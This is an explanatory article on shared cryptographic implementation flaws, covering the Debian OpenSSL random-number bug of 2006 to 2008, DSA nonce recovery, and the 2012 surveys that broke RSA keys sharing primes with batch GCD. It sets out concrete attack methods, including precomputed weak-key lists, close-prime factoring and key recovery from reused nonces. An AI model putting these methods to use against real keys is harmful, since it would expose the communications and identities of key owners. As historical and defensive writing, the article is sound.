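# Shared cryptographic implementation flaws that weakened many keys at once

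## How keys come to depend on shared software and chips

Web traffic, remote logins, identity cards and digital money all rely on cryptographic keys, which are large numbers that an attacker must not be able to guess. A program or chip almost always chooses these numbers, and in most products it comes from an outside supplier with many other customers. If it chooses badly, an attacker can work out the keys of all those customers, even though the encryption method is sound and nobody has stolen anything. A shared implementation flaw is a mistake of this kind, in code or a chip that carries out a cryptographic method and that many separate products or organisations use. Well-documented cases include the OpenSSL library in Debian Linux (2006 to 2008), network devices whose keys shared prime numbers (2012), an RSA library from the chip maker Infineon on which national ID cards relied (2017),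 and cryptocurrency wallets that thieves emptied in 2026.

### Public and private keys

In the older kind of encryption, both parties use the same secret key, so they must first find a safe way to share it. Public-key cryptography removes that step by giving each owner a private key, which the owner keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone can see. A sender encrypts a message with the recipient's public key, and only the private key can decrypt it. The owner can also sign a document with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. In 1978, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman presented a scheme in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems* in which publishing the encryption key does not reveal the decryption key. The scheme became known as RSA, after their initials. In the talk *Broken cryptographic keys in embedded devices*, Böck calls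 RSA the most common public-key algorithm.

An RSA key begins as two secret prime numbers, p and q. The owner publishes their product N, called the modulus, and a second number e, called the exponent. *Mining Your Ps and Qs* (Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues, 2012) describes the private key as a number d for which e times d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1).

As an example with small numbers, let p = 43, q = 47 and e = 5. Then N = 43 × 47 = 2021, and (p − 1)(q − 1) = 42 × 46 = 1932. The private key is d = 773, because 5 × 773 = 3865 = 2 × 1932 + 1. To encrypt the number 100, a sender raises it to the fifth power, divides by 2021 and keeps the remainder, 1055. To decrypt it, the owner raises 1055 to the power 773, divides by 2021 and gets back 100 as the remainder.

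An eavesdropper sees 2021, 5 and 1055. To find the private key, 773, the eavesdropper needs 1932, and the direct way to get it is to factor 2021 into its two primes, 43 and 47. The eavesdropper can then repeat the owner's calculation. This takes a minute with a pencil for a four-digit modulus, but the rules for public web certificates require a modulus of at least 2048 bits, or about 617 decimal digits. When Heninger and colleagues wrote in 2012, the longest RSA modulus publicly factored had 768 bits, and factoring it had taken several years of distributed computing.

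A long modulus protects the owner only if factoring it is the attacker's easiest route. The owner's software generated the primes p and q from random numbers, so an attacker who can reproduce those numbers can run the same software and obtain the same primes. The attacker can check a guess by multiplying the resulting primes and comparing the product with the published modulus, and can test millions of guesses this way without contacting the owner. Eastlake, Schiller and Crocker (2005) warned in *Randomness Requirements for Security*, an Internet best-practice document, that reproducing the conditions under which a secret arose may be easier than searching through all possible secrets.

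### Entropy and search space

How many guesses the attacker needs depends on the secret's entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable it is. A secret with n bits of entropy is one of 2^n equally likely values, which make up the search space. On average, the attacker finds the right value after trying half of them. Each extra bit doubles the work. The table assumes an attacker who tests one million candidate keys per second.

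| Entropy | Candidates | Time to test all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 15 bits | 32,768 | 0.03 seconds |
| 40 bits | about 1.1 trillion | about 13 days |
| 128 bits | about 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^25 years |

A thousand such machines would cut the 40-bit search to about 18 minutes, but the 128-bit search would still take about 10^22 years.

The length of a key is only an upper limit on its entropy. Eastlake and colleagues give the example of a 128-bit key that software derives from an 8-bit starting value. The software can produce only 256 different keys, one for each starting value, even though 128 bits allow 2^128 possibilities. An attacker who knows the software can list all 256 keys.

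Average entropy can also be misleading. Suppose a faulty generator returns zero half the time and an excellent random number the other half. The usual formula gives its output about 64 bits of entropy, but an attacker who tries only zero breaks half of the keys. The same document therefore uses a stricter measure, min-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the most likely value and is one bit for this generator.

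### Seeds and generators

Computers are deterministic machines, so unpredictability has to come from outside the program. A hardware random number generator draws bits from a physical process such as thermal noise in a circuit. Software can also collect unpredictable details from its surroundings, for instance the exact timing of keystrokes or the small variations in a disk's rotation. The amount that a system needs is small. In the estimate of Eastlake and colleagues, a few hundred random bits at start-up or once a day are enough, because a pseudorandom number generator can stretch them. This is an algorithm that takes a starting value, the seed, and computes from it a long sequence that looks random. (A cryptocurrency wallet has a seed in a similar sense: one secret from which the wallet derives all of its keys.)

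A pseudorandom generator is safe if its seed is unpredictable and its algorithm is well designed. But the same seed always gives the same sequence, so the output can never be harder to guess than the seed. The computer's clock is a tempting but weak seed. If it counts in seconds and the attacker knows the day the owner made the key, there are only 86,400 possible seeds, or about 16 bits. A finer clock helps less than its specification suggests, because some systems report the time in microseconds but the last digits never change. Serial numbers are also guessable, because their structure and the date of manufacture narrow the possibilities.

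Statistical tests of the output will not reveal the problem. They check, for example, whether ones and zeros are equally common and whether patterns repeat too often, but security depends on what an attacker knows. A good pseudorandom generator passes these tests from any seed, including one that an attacker can guess at the first try. Eastlake and colleagues give the example of encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with AES, a standard encryption algorithm, under a fixed key that everyone knows. The results have excellent statistical properties but are completely predictable. Dice rolls stored as text characters fail the tests because most of the bits in each character never vary, yet nobody can predict the rolls.

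Hashing a weak seed does not make it strong either. A hash function turns any input into a fixed-length string that bears no visible relation to it, but 32,768 possible seeds give at most 32,768 possible hashes, and the attacker can hash each candidate too. A deliberately slow hash makes each guess take longer but does not add candidates. Combining several weak inputs has a similar limit. Four values with 12 bits of unpredictability each contain at most 48 bits in total, however long a string the software makes from them.

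The usual defence against a broken hardware generator is to mix its output with other unpredictable sources. A strong mixing function preserves the entropy of any good source, even if the others have failed. This works only insofar as the sources fail independently. Eastlake and colleagues describe a program that takes one bit from each of two clocks, both accurate to a few seconds, according to whether the number of minutes since midnight is odd or even. If the program reads the clocks at long random intervals, each bit looks random by itself. But if it combines the bits by recording only whether they differ, the result is almost always "no", because the clocks show nearly the same time.

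### Certificates and revocation

A public key does not show whose it is, so the web relies on certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a named person, site or device. A certification authority signs them, and browsers accept its signature because they come with a built-in list of trusted authorities. The authorities and browser makers agree on common rules in a voluntary body, the CA/Browser Forum, whose *Latest Baseline Requirements* set out what an authority must check before it signs. Most of the checks concern identity, especially whether the applicant controls the site's domain name. The rules forbid the authority to generate the key pair for a web server, so the applicant's own software or device generates it, and the authority sees only the public key. The authority must refuse keys with certain known flaws, including the Debian and Infineon flaws, but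 this does not protect against flaws that nobody has discovered yet.

Revocation is the public withdrawal of a certificate before it expires. An authority must revoke a certificate within 24 hours of learning of a proven method for easily computing the private key from the public one, and within five days if there is clear evidence that the key was generated by a flawed method. The rules exempt certificates that last only a few days. After revoking a certificate, the authority adds it to a signed list that browsers can download. The rules recommend but do not require that anyone relying on a certificate check its status.

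This last step has caused trouble for years. Authorities also used to answer queries about individual certificates through a protocol called OCSP, but *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* announced that Let's Encrypt, a large authority, would shut down its service in August 2025. Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP* describes the industry as avoiding its long-running problems with revocation checking by letting certificates expire sooner. New web certificates have been limited to 200 days since March 2026, and the limit will fall to 47 days in March 2029. Expiry does not remove a weak key if the owner reuses it in the next certificate, but renewal gives the authority another chance to refuse it.

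Many keys have no certificate. SSH, the usual protocol for logging in to remote machines, mostly works without certificate authorities. The user's program stores a server's public key at the first connection and accepts it from then on. Cryptocurrency wallets don't use an authority either. In both cases, no third party can revoke a weak key, so the owner has to learn of the problem and act.

### From the component to its users

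Several organisations are usually involved between the code that makes a key and the person who depends on it. An operating system or a chip supplies random numbers, and a cryptographic library uses them to compute keys. A manufacturer builds the library into a router, a printer or a smart card, an organisation buys the product, and its staff or customers use it. Each layer relies on the one below, so keys can be guessable either because the library received guessable numbers or because it misused good ones.

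Böck came across a chain of the second kind when he searched large public collections of RSA keys for a particular weakness. He found 155 weak keys in self-signed device certificates and traced them to Fujifilm printers. Another 17 were in publicly trusted web certificates. He tried to contact the domain owners and learned in two cases that Canon printers had made the keys. Both brands used the same cryptographic module from Rambus. In every weak key, p and q were neighbouring primes, as if the software had drawn one random number and used the next two primes after it as p and q.

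The key with modulus 2021 has the same fault, since its primes, 43 and 47, are also close together. When two primes are close together, both are near the square root of their product. The square root of 2021 is just under 45. The square of 45 is 2025, which exceeds 2021 by 4, the square of 2, so the primes are 45 − 2 and 45 + 2. Much the same few steps break a 2048-bit key from the faulty module. The random number at the start may have been good, so a shared flaw need not be a shortage of entropy and can be anything in the component that lets an attacker find the secret quickly.

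The owner of such a printer had almost no way to notice the problem. A weak key has the right length, encrypts, decrypts and signs exactly as a strong one does, and works in every program that uses it. Detecting the fault requires either the code that made the key or a large number of other keys to compare it with, and the owner normally has neither. In a news release from the Jacobs School of Engineering at the University of California, San Diego, Heninger said the only fix was for manufacturers and software developers to generate keys with good randomness. That is right for future keys, but for keys already in use, someone further down the supply chain also has to act.

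### How the flaw differs from other failures

A fast way to factor large numbers would break every RSA key, whatever software had generated it. An implementation flaw weakens only the keys generated by the flawed component. Theft can compromise even a strong key, but only one owner's at a time, because the thief has to break into a server to copy each one. An attacker exploiting a shared flaw doesn't need to break into any server. If the flaw limits the component to a small set of seeds, one list of candidate keys can work against every user of that component.

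A deliberate backdoor can produce keys with the same weakness as an accidental flaw, and it may be impossible to tell the two apart from the keys alone. But somebody planned the backdoor and knows of it from the first day, while an accidental flaw may go unknown to everyone, including attackers, for years. Static keys are a related problem. Böck notes that manufacturers surprisingly often ship one fixed private key in the firmware of every device, so anyone who extracts it from one unit has it for all of them. In that case the device doesn't generate a key at all, and the error lies in the design.

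Bugs that leak memory are perhaps the easiest to confuse with flaws that weaken keys, because they also occur in widely used libraries and can expose many private keys. But the keys they expose were sound when the software made them, so an owner who installs the fix before anyone exploits the bug can keep the old key. A flaw in key generation makes the key itself weak, so the owner can't safely keep it. Software chooses the random numbers for an RSA key pair only once, when it creates the pair, and the owner may then use that pair for years. Updating the library changes how it generates new keys but leaves existing ones as easy to guess as before.

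The owner must therefore generate a new key pair with sound software, replace and revoke any certificate for the old key, and replace the old public key wherever other people's systems have stored it. Heninger and colleagues point out, however, that in some older ways of setting up a web connection, the client encrypts the session's secret with the server's RSA key. Anyone who recorded such a connection can decrypt it once they have worked out the private key, even if the server has since replaced it.

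## The Debian OpenSSL random-number bug, 2006 to 2008

Debian is a free operating system based on Linux. Its volunteers package software written by other projects, including OpenSSL, a library that many servers use to generate keys and encrypt connections. In 2006, the maintainer of Debian's OpenSSL package removed two lines of code to stop a debugging tool from printing warnings. One of the lines had fed unpredictable data into the library's random number generator. As a result, until May 2008, OpenSSL on Debian and on derived systems such as Ubuntu could generate so few different keys that an attacker could compute them all in advance. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2008-0166.

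### Two identical lines

The debugging tool was Valgrind, which runs a program and reports memory errors, such as reading memory the program has never written to. This uninitialised memory holds whatever was there before, and relying on it is normally a bug. OpenSSL's developers deliberately mixed it into the entropy pool, the internal state of their random number generator, in case it was slightly unpredictable. Cox (2008), in *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco*, counts at least three places where they did this and considers it defensible in theory but mostly wishful thinking. Programmers who ran Valgrind on their own applications got many warnings about OpenSSL.

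On 19 April 2006, Richard Kettlewell filed Debian's *Bug#363516*, a request to make the random number generator (RNG) run without these warnings. The package's maintainer, Kurt Roeckx, traced them to two lines in one file. Both contained the instruction `MD_Update(&m,buf,j);`, which feeds j bytes from the memory area buf into a running hash. On 1 May he asked on openssl-dev, an OpenSSL mailing list, what people thought about removing both lines. He said the only effect he could see was that the pool might receive less entropy, but that he had "no idea what effect this really has on the RNG".

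Cox reproduces the two substantive replies. Ulf Möller, writing from an openssl.org address, thought that uninitialised data contained little entropy and answered, "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them." The other correspondent had compiled OpenSSL with PURIFY, an existing setting named after another memory checker, and had got no warnings from OpenSSL's code. This correspondent agreed that leaving out the uninitialised memory would help. Roeckx removed both lines. Debian's tracker closed the bug report on 14 May 2006, although the 2008 advisory lists a later package version, dated 17 September 2006, as the first vulnerable one.

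The two lines belonged to different functions. Programs call RAND_bytes to get random numbers and supply a memory area for the result. One of the lines mixed the area's old contents into the pool before RAND_bytes filled it. These contents were often uninitialised, which caused most of the warnings, and the generator did not rely on any unpredictability in them. OpenSSL's developers had already provided a setting, PURIFY, that switches this line off. Debian left it out even after the repair. When a correspondent asked about the remains of the patch years later, Roeckx (2013) answered in *Valgrind patch leftovers* that there was nothing wrong with them.

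RAND_add, by contrast, takes in random data from outside. When a program starts, OpenSSL reads random bytes from the operating system and passes them to RAND_add, and the line that Roeckx removed mixed them into the pool. Valgrind also produced a warning here, because OpenSSL sometimes passed on a memory area that it had only partly filled. *Debian vulnerability has widespread effects* (Edge, 2008), an article for the Linux news site LWN, says that removing the line in RAND_bytes might marginally reduce the entropy in the pool, whereas removing the one in RAND_add effectively stopped any from entering.

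*When Private Keys are Public* (Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues, 2009) reports that the altered RAND_add still mixed in the length of the data but no longer the data itself. The function also kept raising the library's estimate of the pool's entropy. RAND_bytes returns an error if this estimate is too low. This was the only built-in check that could have stopped a program from using an empty pool, and it never did because the estimate kept rising.

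The pool now started from zero in every program and then changed only with the program's own sequence of calls, which an attacker can reproduce. The only input that still varied was the process ID, a number that the operating system assigns to each running program. RAND_bytes mixes it in so that two copies of a program don't produce the same random numbers after one process splits into two, and the ID doesn't need to be secret for that. Cox argues that the process ID also hid the bug, because without it every Debian machine would have made the same key, and somebody would probably have noticed before the faulty package reached a stable release.

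### Counting the remaining keys

Linux at the time numbered processes only up to about 32,768, so the process ID contributed at most 15 bits of randomness. According to Cox, Debian's key-making program could generate 32,767 different SSH keys of a given type and size. Each type and size has its own set of keys, because the program requests different amounts of data from the generator and uses the results differently. The keys also depend on the processor, because OpenSSL mixes in the process ID as the computer stores it in memory. The stored form differs between 32-bit and 64-bit machines, and between processors that store the bytes of a number in opposite orders. Yilek and colleagues distinguished three such architectures.

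The RSA keys of web servers had one more source of variation. OpenSSL's command-line tool looked for extra random data in a file called .rnd in the user's home directory. Because of the bug, only the file's length mattered, so all .rnd files of the usual 1024 bytes had the same effect. If the file was missing, older and newer versions of OpenSSL behaved differently. There were therefore three cases for each of the 32,768 process IDs on each of three architectures, or 32,768 × 3 × 3 = 294,912 keys in total.

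| Keys of one type and size | One architecture | Three architectures |
|---|---|---|
| SSH keys | 32,767 | about 98,000 |
| RSA keys from OpenSSL's command-line tool | 98,304 | 294,912 |

The largest number in the table corresponds to about 18 bits of entropy, whether the key is 512 or 8192 bits long. Yilek and colleagues generated the full set for eight common key sizes, about 2.4 million keys. They estimate that an attacker would need hours to days to prepare such a list. To break a web server's key, the attacker then only has to find its public key in the list and read the private key next to it.

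By 15 May 2008, according to a reader's comment under Edge's article, Metasploit, a project that makes software for testing break-ins, had published the common SSH keys for PC processors. It generated a key for each process ID from 1 to 32,767 by making the operating system report that ID. An attacker who wanted to log in as somebody else but didn't know the victim's public key had to try the listed keys on the server one by one. Metasploit therefore suggested starting with process IDs below 200 for keys that a machine makes when it boots, and between 500 and 10,000 for keys that users make themselves.

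### DSA keys made on sound machines

Some keys were at risk even though a sound machine had made them. They belonged to DSA, the Digital Signature Algorithm, which many SSH users had chosen instead of RSA. Each DSA signature requires a new secret random number, k. The signature itself consists of two numbers, r and s. The signer calculates r from k and some public values, and then calculates

s = k^-1 (H + x·r) mod q,

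where H is a hash of the message, x is the private key and q is a public prime number. "Mod q" means the remainder after division by q, and k^-1 is the number that gives a remainder of 1 when multiplied by k. Everything here except k and x is visible to anyone who has the message and the signature. Someone who also learns k can rearrange the equation and obtain the private key:

x = r^-1 (s·k − H) mod q.

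For example, let q = 23, r = 9, s = 18, k = 5 and H = 4. Then s·k − H = 90 − 4 = 86, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 23. The inverse of 9 modulo 23 is 18, because 9 × 18 = 162 = 7 × 23 + 1. Dividing 18 × 17 = 306 by 23 leaves a remainder of 7, which is the private key.

On an affected Debian machine, k came from the broken generator. An attacker with one signature, such as the operator of a server that the user had logged in to, could try each of the few possible values of k and check which one produced the signature's r. In the example, the signer might have calculated r by raising 2 to the power k, taking the remainder after division by 47, and then taking the remainder of that after division by 23. Guessing k = 5 gives 32 and then 9, which matches r.

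A repeated k is just as dangerous, even if nobody can guess it. If the owner signs another message with hash H = 10 and the generator returns 5 again, the new signature is r = 9 and s = 10. Anyone who sees both signatures can tell from the repeated r that k was reused, and can find k by dividing the difference between the two hashes by the difference between the two values of s. Here the differences are 4 − 10 = −6, which is equivalent to 17 modulo 23, and 18 − 10 = 8. The inverse of 8 is 3, so k is 17 × 3 = 51, which is equivalent to 5.

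Debian's security team therefore told users to treat any DSA key as compromised if they had ever used it for signing or logging in on an affected system, according to the copy of the advisory in Launchpad's *Predictable random number generator in openssl*. RSA keys generated on unaffected machines did not have this problem, because an RSA signature in SSH does not depend on a secret random number.

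### Discovery and disclosure

Luciano Bello, a Debian developer, discovered the flaw by accident. In a chat log that a reader posted under Cox's article, Bello explains that he needed many prime numbers and sometimes got repeats. Cox points out that a single run of a program would not have produced the repeats, since each run's output was random by any test he could think of. Repeats appear only when separate runs have the same process ID. If process IDs were evenly spread, a collection of about 214 keys of the same kind would have a 50% chance of containing a duplicate.

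Ryan Finnie had seen such duplicates almost a year earlier. Finnie (2024) recalls in *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* that he ran virtual servers for a marketing company and set up each new one with the same script. A few months after Debian released version 4.0 in April 2007, he noticed that more than half of the servers running it had the same SSH host key, the key by which a server identifies itself. Smaller groups shared other keys. He tried to reproduce the effect on test servers and failed, so he replaced the duplicate keys and did not report the problem.

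The 2008 advisory explained both observations. Finnie's script installed the SSH server very early, after a fixed number of other programs had run, so the key-generation program usually got the same process ID. When he investigated, he typed extra commands or edited the script first, and each extra process changed that ID. His replacement keys were no longer identical, but if he generated them with the same faulty package, an attacker could guess them as easily as the old ones.

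Roeckx restored the line in RAND_add on 7 May 2008, according to Cook's slides *Entropy Gradient Reversal*. The repair was visible in a public repository, and early the next day Florian Weimer of Debian warned other distributors that the issue was already "semi-public". Debian published its advisory, Weimer (2008), *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*, on 13 May. Anyone watching the repository therefore had five or six days to attack keys whose owners did not know about the problem. Edge (2008) calls this "unbelievably bad security protocol" in *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation*, though he knew of no reported attacks.

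The affected keys included those for SSH, web certificates, private networks built with OpenVPN, and DNSSEC, which protects the Internet's directory of domain names. GnuPG, an email encryption program, was safe because it did not use OpenSSL's generator. To help users find the keys they had to replace, Debian and Ubuntu distributed blacklists containing hashes of the known weak keys, along with programs to check users' keys against them. CERT, a computer-security response organisation, warned in an advisory that updated SSH servers might refuse users who still had weak keys.

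The blacklists were also necessary on systems that had never run the faulty code. If a user made a key pair on a Debian laptop and copied the public key to a server with a different operating system, an attacker could guess the private key and log in to that server. Ubuntu's *CVE-2008-0166* (2008) lists the SSH and OpenSSL key blacklists among the updates for Ubuntu 6.06, although that release's OpenSSL did not contain the flaw. Debian turned off key-based logins on its own servers. It also reset all passwords, because an attacker could have decrypted recorded SSH sessions and read the passwords in them.

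A blacklist can detect only the weak keys that someone has generated for it. Debian's first detector covered only SSH keys and OpenVPN secrets of default lengths, generated on processors with the more common byte order. One reader of Edge's first article had quite a few keys of 1023 and 2047 bits, which Metasploit's original lists did not contain. Ubuntu was ahead of Debian on web certificates. On 19 May, Martin (2008) proposed in *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* that Debian adopt Ubuntu's blacklist, but he was unsure how to make users check all their keys.

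### The dispute over blame

OpenSSL's developers blamed Debian the same day. In *The perils of security tools*, Laurie (2008), a member of OpenSSL's core team, argued that distributions should send their changes to a program's original authors instead of patching it themselves. His maxim was "never fix a bug you don't understand." The patch's history partly supports him. According to a discussion on the blog Financial Cryptography (2008), Kettlewell had asked only about the harmless line, and Roeckx extended the change to the critical one. Cox notes that Kettlewell had also proposed a correct fix. Because warnings also came from elsewhere, Roeckx concluded, wrongly but understandably, that the fault had to be in RAND_add. One of the replies to him had mentioned the PURIFY setting, which would have safely silenced most of the warnings.

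A blog post, *Thoughtfulness on the OpenSSL bug*, objects that Laurie's maxim is useless because programmers often do not realise when they have misunderstood something. The objection is fair in general but a weak defence of this patch, because Roeckx knew that he did not understand the code and said so. A better defence is that he then asked the OpenSSL project about it.

The code was easy to misread. Two identical lines did very different things, no comment explained either of them, and since one was already optional, the other looked optional too. The best evidence of this is Hudson (2008), *The actual change*, a message to Debian's OpenSSL maintainers. Hudson had handled vulnerabilities in commercial security software. He read the patch after the announcement, already knowing that it contained a serious flaw, and still missed the difference in what the two lines did on first reading.

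When Roeckx asked about the lines on the openssl-dev list, he quoted them without naming the functions that contained them and did not mention that he would ship the result to all of Debian's users. Coker (2008), in *Security Flaws in Free Software*, suggests that Möller may have thought the question concerned only a debugging version. Cox first read the exchange as being about the production version, but after a reader objected, he conceded that a reading like Coker's was possible. Cox also suspects that Möller answered without looking up the code. Laurie later said that openssl-dev was the wrong list for such a question. But Edge found that OpenSSL's website described openssl-dev as the place to discuss the library's development, and that the address Laurie recommended appeared nowhere in the documentation.

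Of the three explanations, the failure of review seems the strongest. Confusing code and mistaken patches are common, and this patch reached so many users because nobody who understood the generator examined the finished change. Roeckx did not send it to OpenSSL, and Edge thinks it very unlikely that the project would have accepted it. Cox believes that a side-by-side comparison of the old and new code would probably have exposed the mistake. This seems somewhat optimistic, since Hudson had to read the whole file to see what the changed lines did.

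Debian was probably not much more careless than its competitors. In *The Debian/Ubuntu SSL bug* (DeKoenigsberg, 2008), a Red Hat employee reports asking a colleague which policies would prevent the same thing in Fedora, the company's community distribution. The colleague did not know. (Red Hat's commercial product did have safeguards, according to the same message.)

### How fast web servers replaced their keys

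Outsiders normally cannot tell whether a server's key is compromised, but anyone with the list of weak Debian keys could recognise one and watch for its replacement. Yilek and colleagues used network records at the University of California, San Diego, to identify 59,100 servers that people on campus had recently contacted over encrypted web connections. From 17 May 2008, four days after the advisory, they connected to each server about once a day for 173 days and saved its certificate.

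Of the 51,838 servers that answered at least once, 751 had a weak key at some point. By the end, 507 of these had a strong key, 206 still had a weak one and 38 had stopped answering. Yilek and colleagues reported that 30% were still vulnerable after almost six months, slightly more than these counts imply (206 of 751 is 27%). Because many servers shared a certificate, the researchers also counted each group of servers with the same certificate once, and by that measure 49% were still vulnerable. The higher figure is consistent with their finding that certificates used on several servers were replaced at about 1.8 times the rate of others. Self-signed certificates were replaced at about 0.4 times the rate of certificates from large authorities.

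Owners replaced the weak Debian keys over a longer period than earlier studies had found for patching ordinary software flaws. About half of the machines vulnerable to a critical flaw typically get the update within 10 to 20 days, and almost none get it after a month or so. Replacement of the weak keys, relative to normal certificate turnover, accelerated until about day 45 and continued for months. This was partly because certificates expire after a year or two, and many owners then make a new key anyway. But when Yilek and colleagues excluded certificates within 30 days of expiry, they still saw substantial replacement after day 75.

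The researchers suggest that delaying key replacement may even have been rational for some administrators. Most browsers did not check for revocation, so an attacker who had worked out the old private key could go on impersonating the site with the old certificate even after the owner replaced it. Replacing the key mainly protected future traffic from eavesdroppers, and that risk grows gradually. This is a plausible explanation for the slow replacement of keys, but the survey recorded only certificates, not administrators' reasons.

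Certification authorities could have forced server owners to replace weak keys by refusing to certify them, and the large authorities did try to detect such keys. Yet in 34 cases a server's new certificate again contained a weak key. In 16 of these, the same authority renewed the certificate for the same key, and in 8 more the owner obtained a certificate for that key from a different authority. Yilek and colleagues conclude that the authorities either did not always check or missed some of the keys.

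The numbers are probably a lower bound on weak keys among these servers, because the researchers could not recognise keys made with unusual settings. They also missed any replacements in the first four days. To estimate how many there were, they obtained records from VeriSign, then the dominant certificate authority, on 366 certificates it had issued at about the time the survey began. Less than 10% of the certificates that these replaced had been revoked, and only three of the revoked ones had weak keys, so there was probably no early rush to replace weak keys, at least among VeriSign's customers. Although one university's traffic is not a random sample of the web, it favours servers that people use.

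### Debian keys in 2013 and 2024

SSH keys do not expire, and some weak ones stayed in use much longer. Heninger (2017), in *Random number generation done wrong*, cites a 2013 scan by Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman in which 31,111 servers, or 0.34% of the SSH servers with RSA keys, still used Debian's weak RSA keys for SSH.

Eleven years after that scan, Hanno Böck found weak Debian keys among the keys used for DKIM, a method by which many mail servers sign outgoing messages. A domain's owner publishes a public key in the domain name system, and the recipient's mail server uses it to check that a message came from that domain. Böck (2024), in *16 years of CVE-2008-0166*, looked up these keys for a list of the million most popular domains and tested them with badkeys, his program for detecting known weak keys. Of 355,055 valid RSA records, 855 (0.24%) contained a weak Debian key.

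These 855 records contained only 22 different keys, and 777 of them had the same one, mostly because customers of one email company, Cakemail, had pointed their records at it. Böck's list of domains includes those of Cisco, Oracle and the password manager 1Password. Anyone could have looked up the private key and sent messages with a valid signature from any of these domains.

Another was entrust.com, which belongs to a certification authority. Entrust was one of only two companies selling certificates for BIMI, a scheme that displays a company's logo next to its emails. Böck found that a valid DKIM signature was enough for Gmail to show the logo, because BIMI does not tie the certificate to the signing key. A forged email from Entrust's domain could therefore have carried the company's logo.

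Böck speculates that some companies may have set up DKIM in 2007, when the standard came out and Debian's generator was still broken, and never changed their keys. The standard does not require them to. The Czech email provider Seznam rejected his report at first because it no longer signed messages with the weak key. But the public key was still in its domain records, so other mail servers would have accepted a forged signature. As with SSH, no certification authority could refuse or revoke the weak keys.

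## Network devices and ID cards that shared prime numbers

In 2012, two research groups collected millions of public keys and broke thousands of RSA keys by searching for pairs that shared a prime number. They did this without knowing what software had made the keys, whereas breaking a Debian key required knowing how Debian's generator had failed. Most of the weak keys belonged to routers, firewalls and other network devices, which had generated them before gathering enough randomness.

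### How a shared prime breaks two keys

Suppose that one device has the modulus 2021 and another has 1591, and imagine that both numbers are too long to factor, as real moduli are. Both are multiples of 43, which is their greatest common divisor (GCD), the largest number that divides both. Euclid's algorithm finds the GCD of two numbers without factoring either. It divides the larger number by the smaller, then divides the smaller number by the remainder, and continues until nothing is left over:

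- 2021 = 1 × 1591 + 430
- 1591 = 3 × 430 + 301
- 430 = 1 × 301 + 129
- 301 = 2 × 129 + 43
- 129 = 3 × 43 + 0

The last remainder before zero, 43, is the GCD. The method works because any number that divides both 2021 and 1591 also divides the remainder, 430, so each step keeps the common divisor while the numbers get smaller. Dividing the two moduli by 43 gives the other primes, 47 and 37, so the attacker can calculate both private keys. The private key for 2021 is 773, as before. For 1591, (43 − 1)(37 − 1) = 1512, and with e = 5 the private key is 605, because 5 × 605 = 3025 = 2 × 1512 + 1.

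Heninger and colleagues needed about 15 microseconds to compute the GCD of two 1024-bit moduli, which were longer than any modulus yet publicly factored.

If two devices have identical moduli, the GCD is the modulus itself, which doesn't help an outsider find its prime factors. But the devices then have the same private key, so the owner of either one can impersonate the other.

### Batch GCD

Heninger and colleagues had 11,170,883 distinct moduli, which form about 6 × 10^13 pairs. At 15 microseconds each, comparing all the pairs would have taken 30 years. They instead used an algorithm by the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein that finds the greatest common divisor (GCD) of each modulus and the product of all the others. If a modulus shares a prime with any other modulus, that prime also divides this product, so one GCD per modulus is enough.

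The algorithm first builds a product tree by multiplying the moduli in pairs, then multiplying the results in pairs, and so on until only one number, P, remains. With the four moduli 2021, 1591, 3127 and 4087, the first two multiply to 3,215,411 and the last two to 12,780,049, and the product of these is P = 41,093,110,135,139.

For each N, the next step is to find the GCD of N and P/N, the product of the other moduli. P/N is enormous, but the GCD depends only on its remainder after division by N. To get this remainder, the program divides P by N², then divides what is left over by N. (Dividing P by N alone would always leave zero, because N is one of P's factors.) For N = 2021, dividing P by 2021² = 4,084,441 leaves 2,607,090, and 2,607,090 / 2021 = 1290. The GCD of 1290 and 2021 is 43, the shared prime. For 3127, the same steps give 1526, which shares no factor with 3127, so that key remains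 unbroken.

With millions of moduli, P is so long that dividing it by every N² would be far too slow. A remainder tree instead works back down the product tree. The program divides P by the squares of the two products just below it, divides each remainder by the squares of the two products below that, and so on. The numbers become about half as long at each level, and the program ends with one short remainder for each modulus.

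In the 2012 study, the tree had 24 levels of about 2 gigabytes each. The computation took 5.5 hours on one processor core, or 1.3 hours on a 16-core machine rented for about $5. A few moduli shared both primes with other keys, so their GCD was the whole modulus. For these, the researchers compared pairs directly.

### The two surveys of 2012

Heninger and colleagues collected most of their keys by scanning the Internet. In October 2011 they checked every public IPv4 address for servers using TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, and obtained 5.8 million different certificates. Between February and April 2012 they did the same for SSH and obtained 3.8 million RSA keys and 2.8 million DSA keys.

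| | TLS hosts | SSH hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Returned a certificate or key | 12,828,613 | 10,216,363 |
| Had the same key as another host | 7,770,232 (60.5%) | 6,642,222 (65.0%) |
| Had the same key in a way that looked unsafe | 714,243 (5.57%) | 981,166 (9.60%) |
| Had an RSA key that the researchers factored | 64,081 (0.50%) | 2,459 (0.03% of those with RSA keys) |
| Had a DSA key that signatures gave away | signatures not collected | 105,728 (1.03%) |

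Most repeated keys were harmless. Large hosting companies use one key on many addresses, and Google used the same key for several of its domains. Of the TLS hosts with unsafe repeats, 670,391 had a default key that the manufacturer had put in every unit. The other 43,852, or 0.34% of all TLS hosts, had apparently generated the same key as another device because of low entropy. The paper's abstract instead gives 0.75% of certificates, which is these 43,852 hosts divided by the number of distinct certificates. For SSH, the researchers could not separate default keys from low-entropy ones, so the 9.60% includes both.

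In *Public Keys*, the second team (Lenstra, Hughes and colleagues) combined existing certificate collections with keys for PGP, an email encryption system, instead of scanning the Internet. This gave them 11.7 million public keys containing 6.4 million distinct RSA moduli. The team found that 4.3% of the certificates shared a modulus with another certificate, though often one with the same owner. Using a similar tree-based method, they factored 12,934 moduli, or 0.2%. These fell into 1,995 groups connected by common primes, the largest containing 4,627 moduli that all shared one prime.

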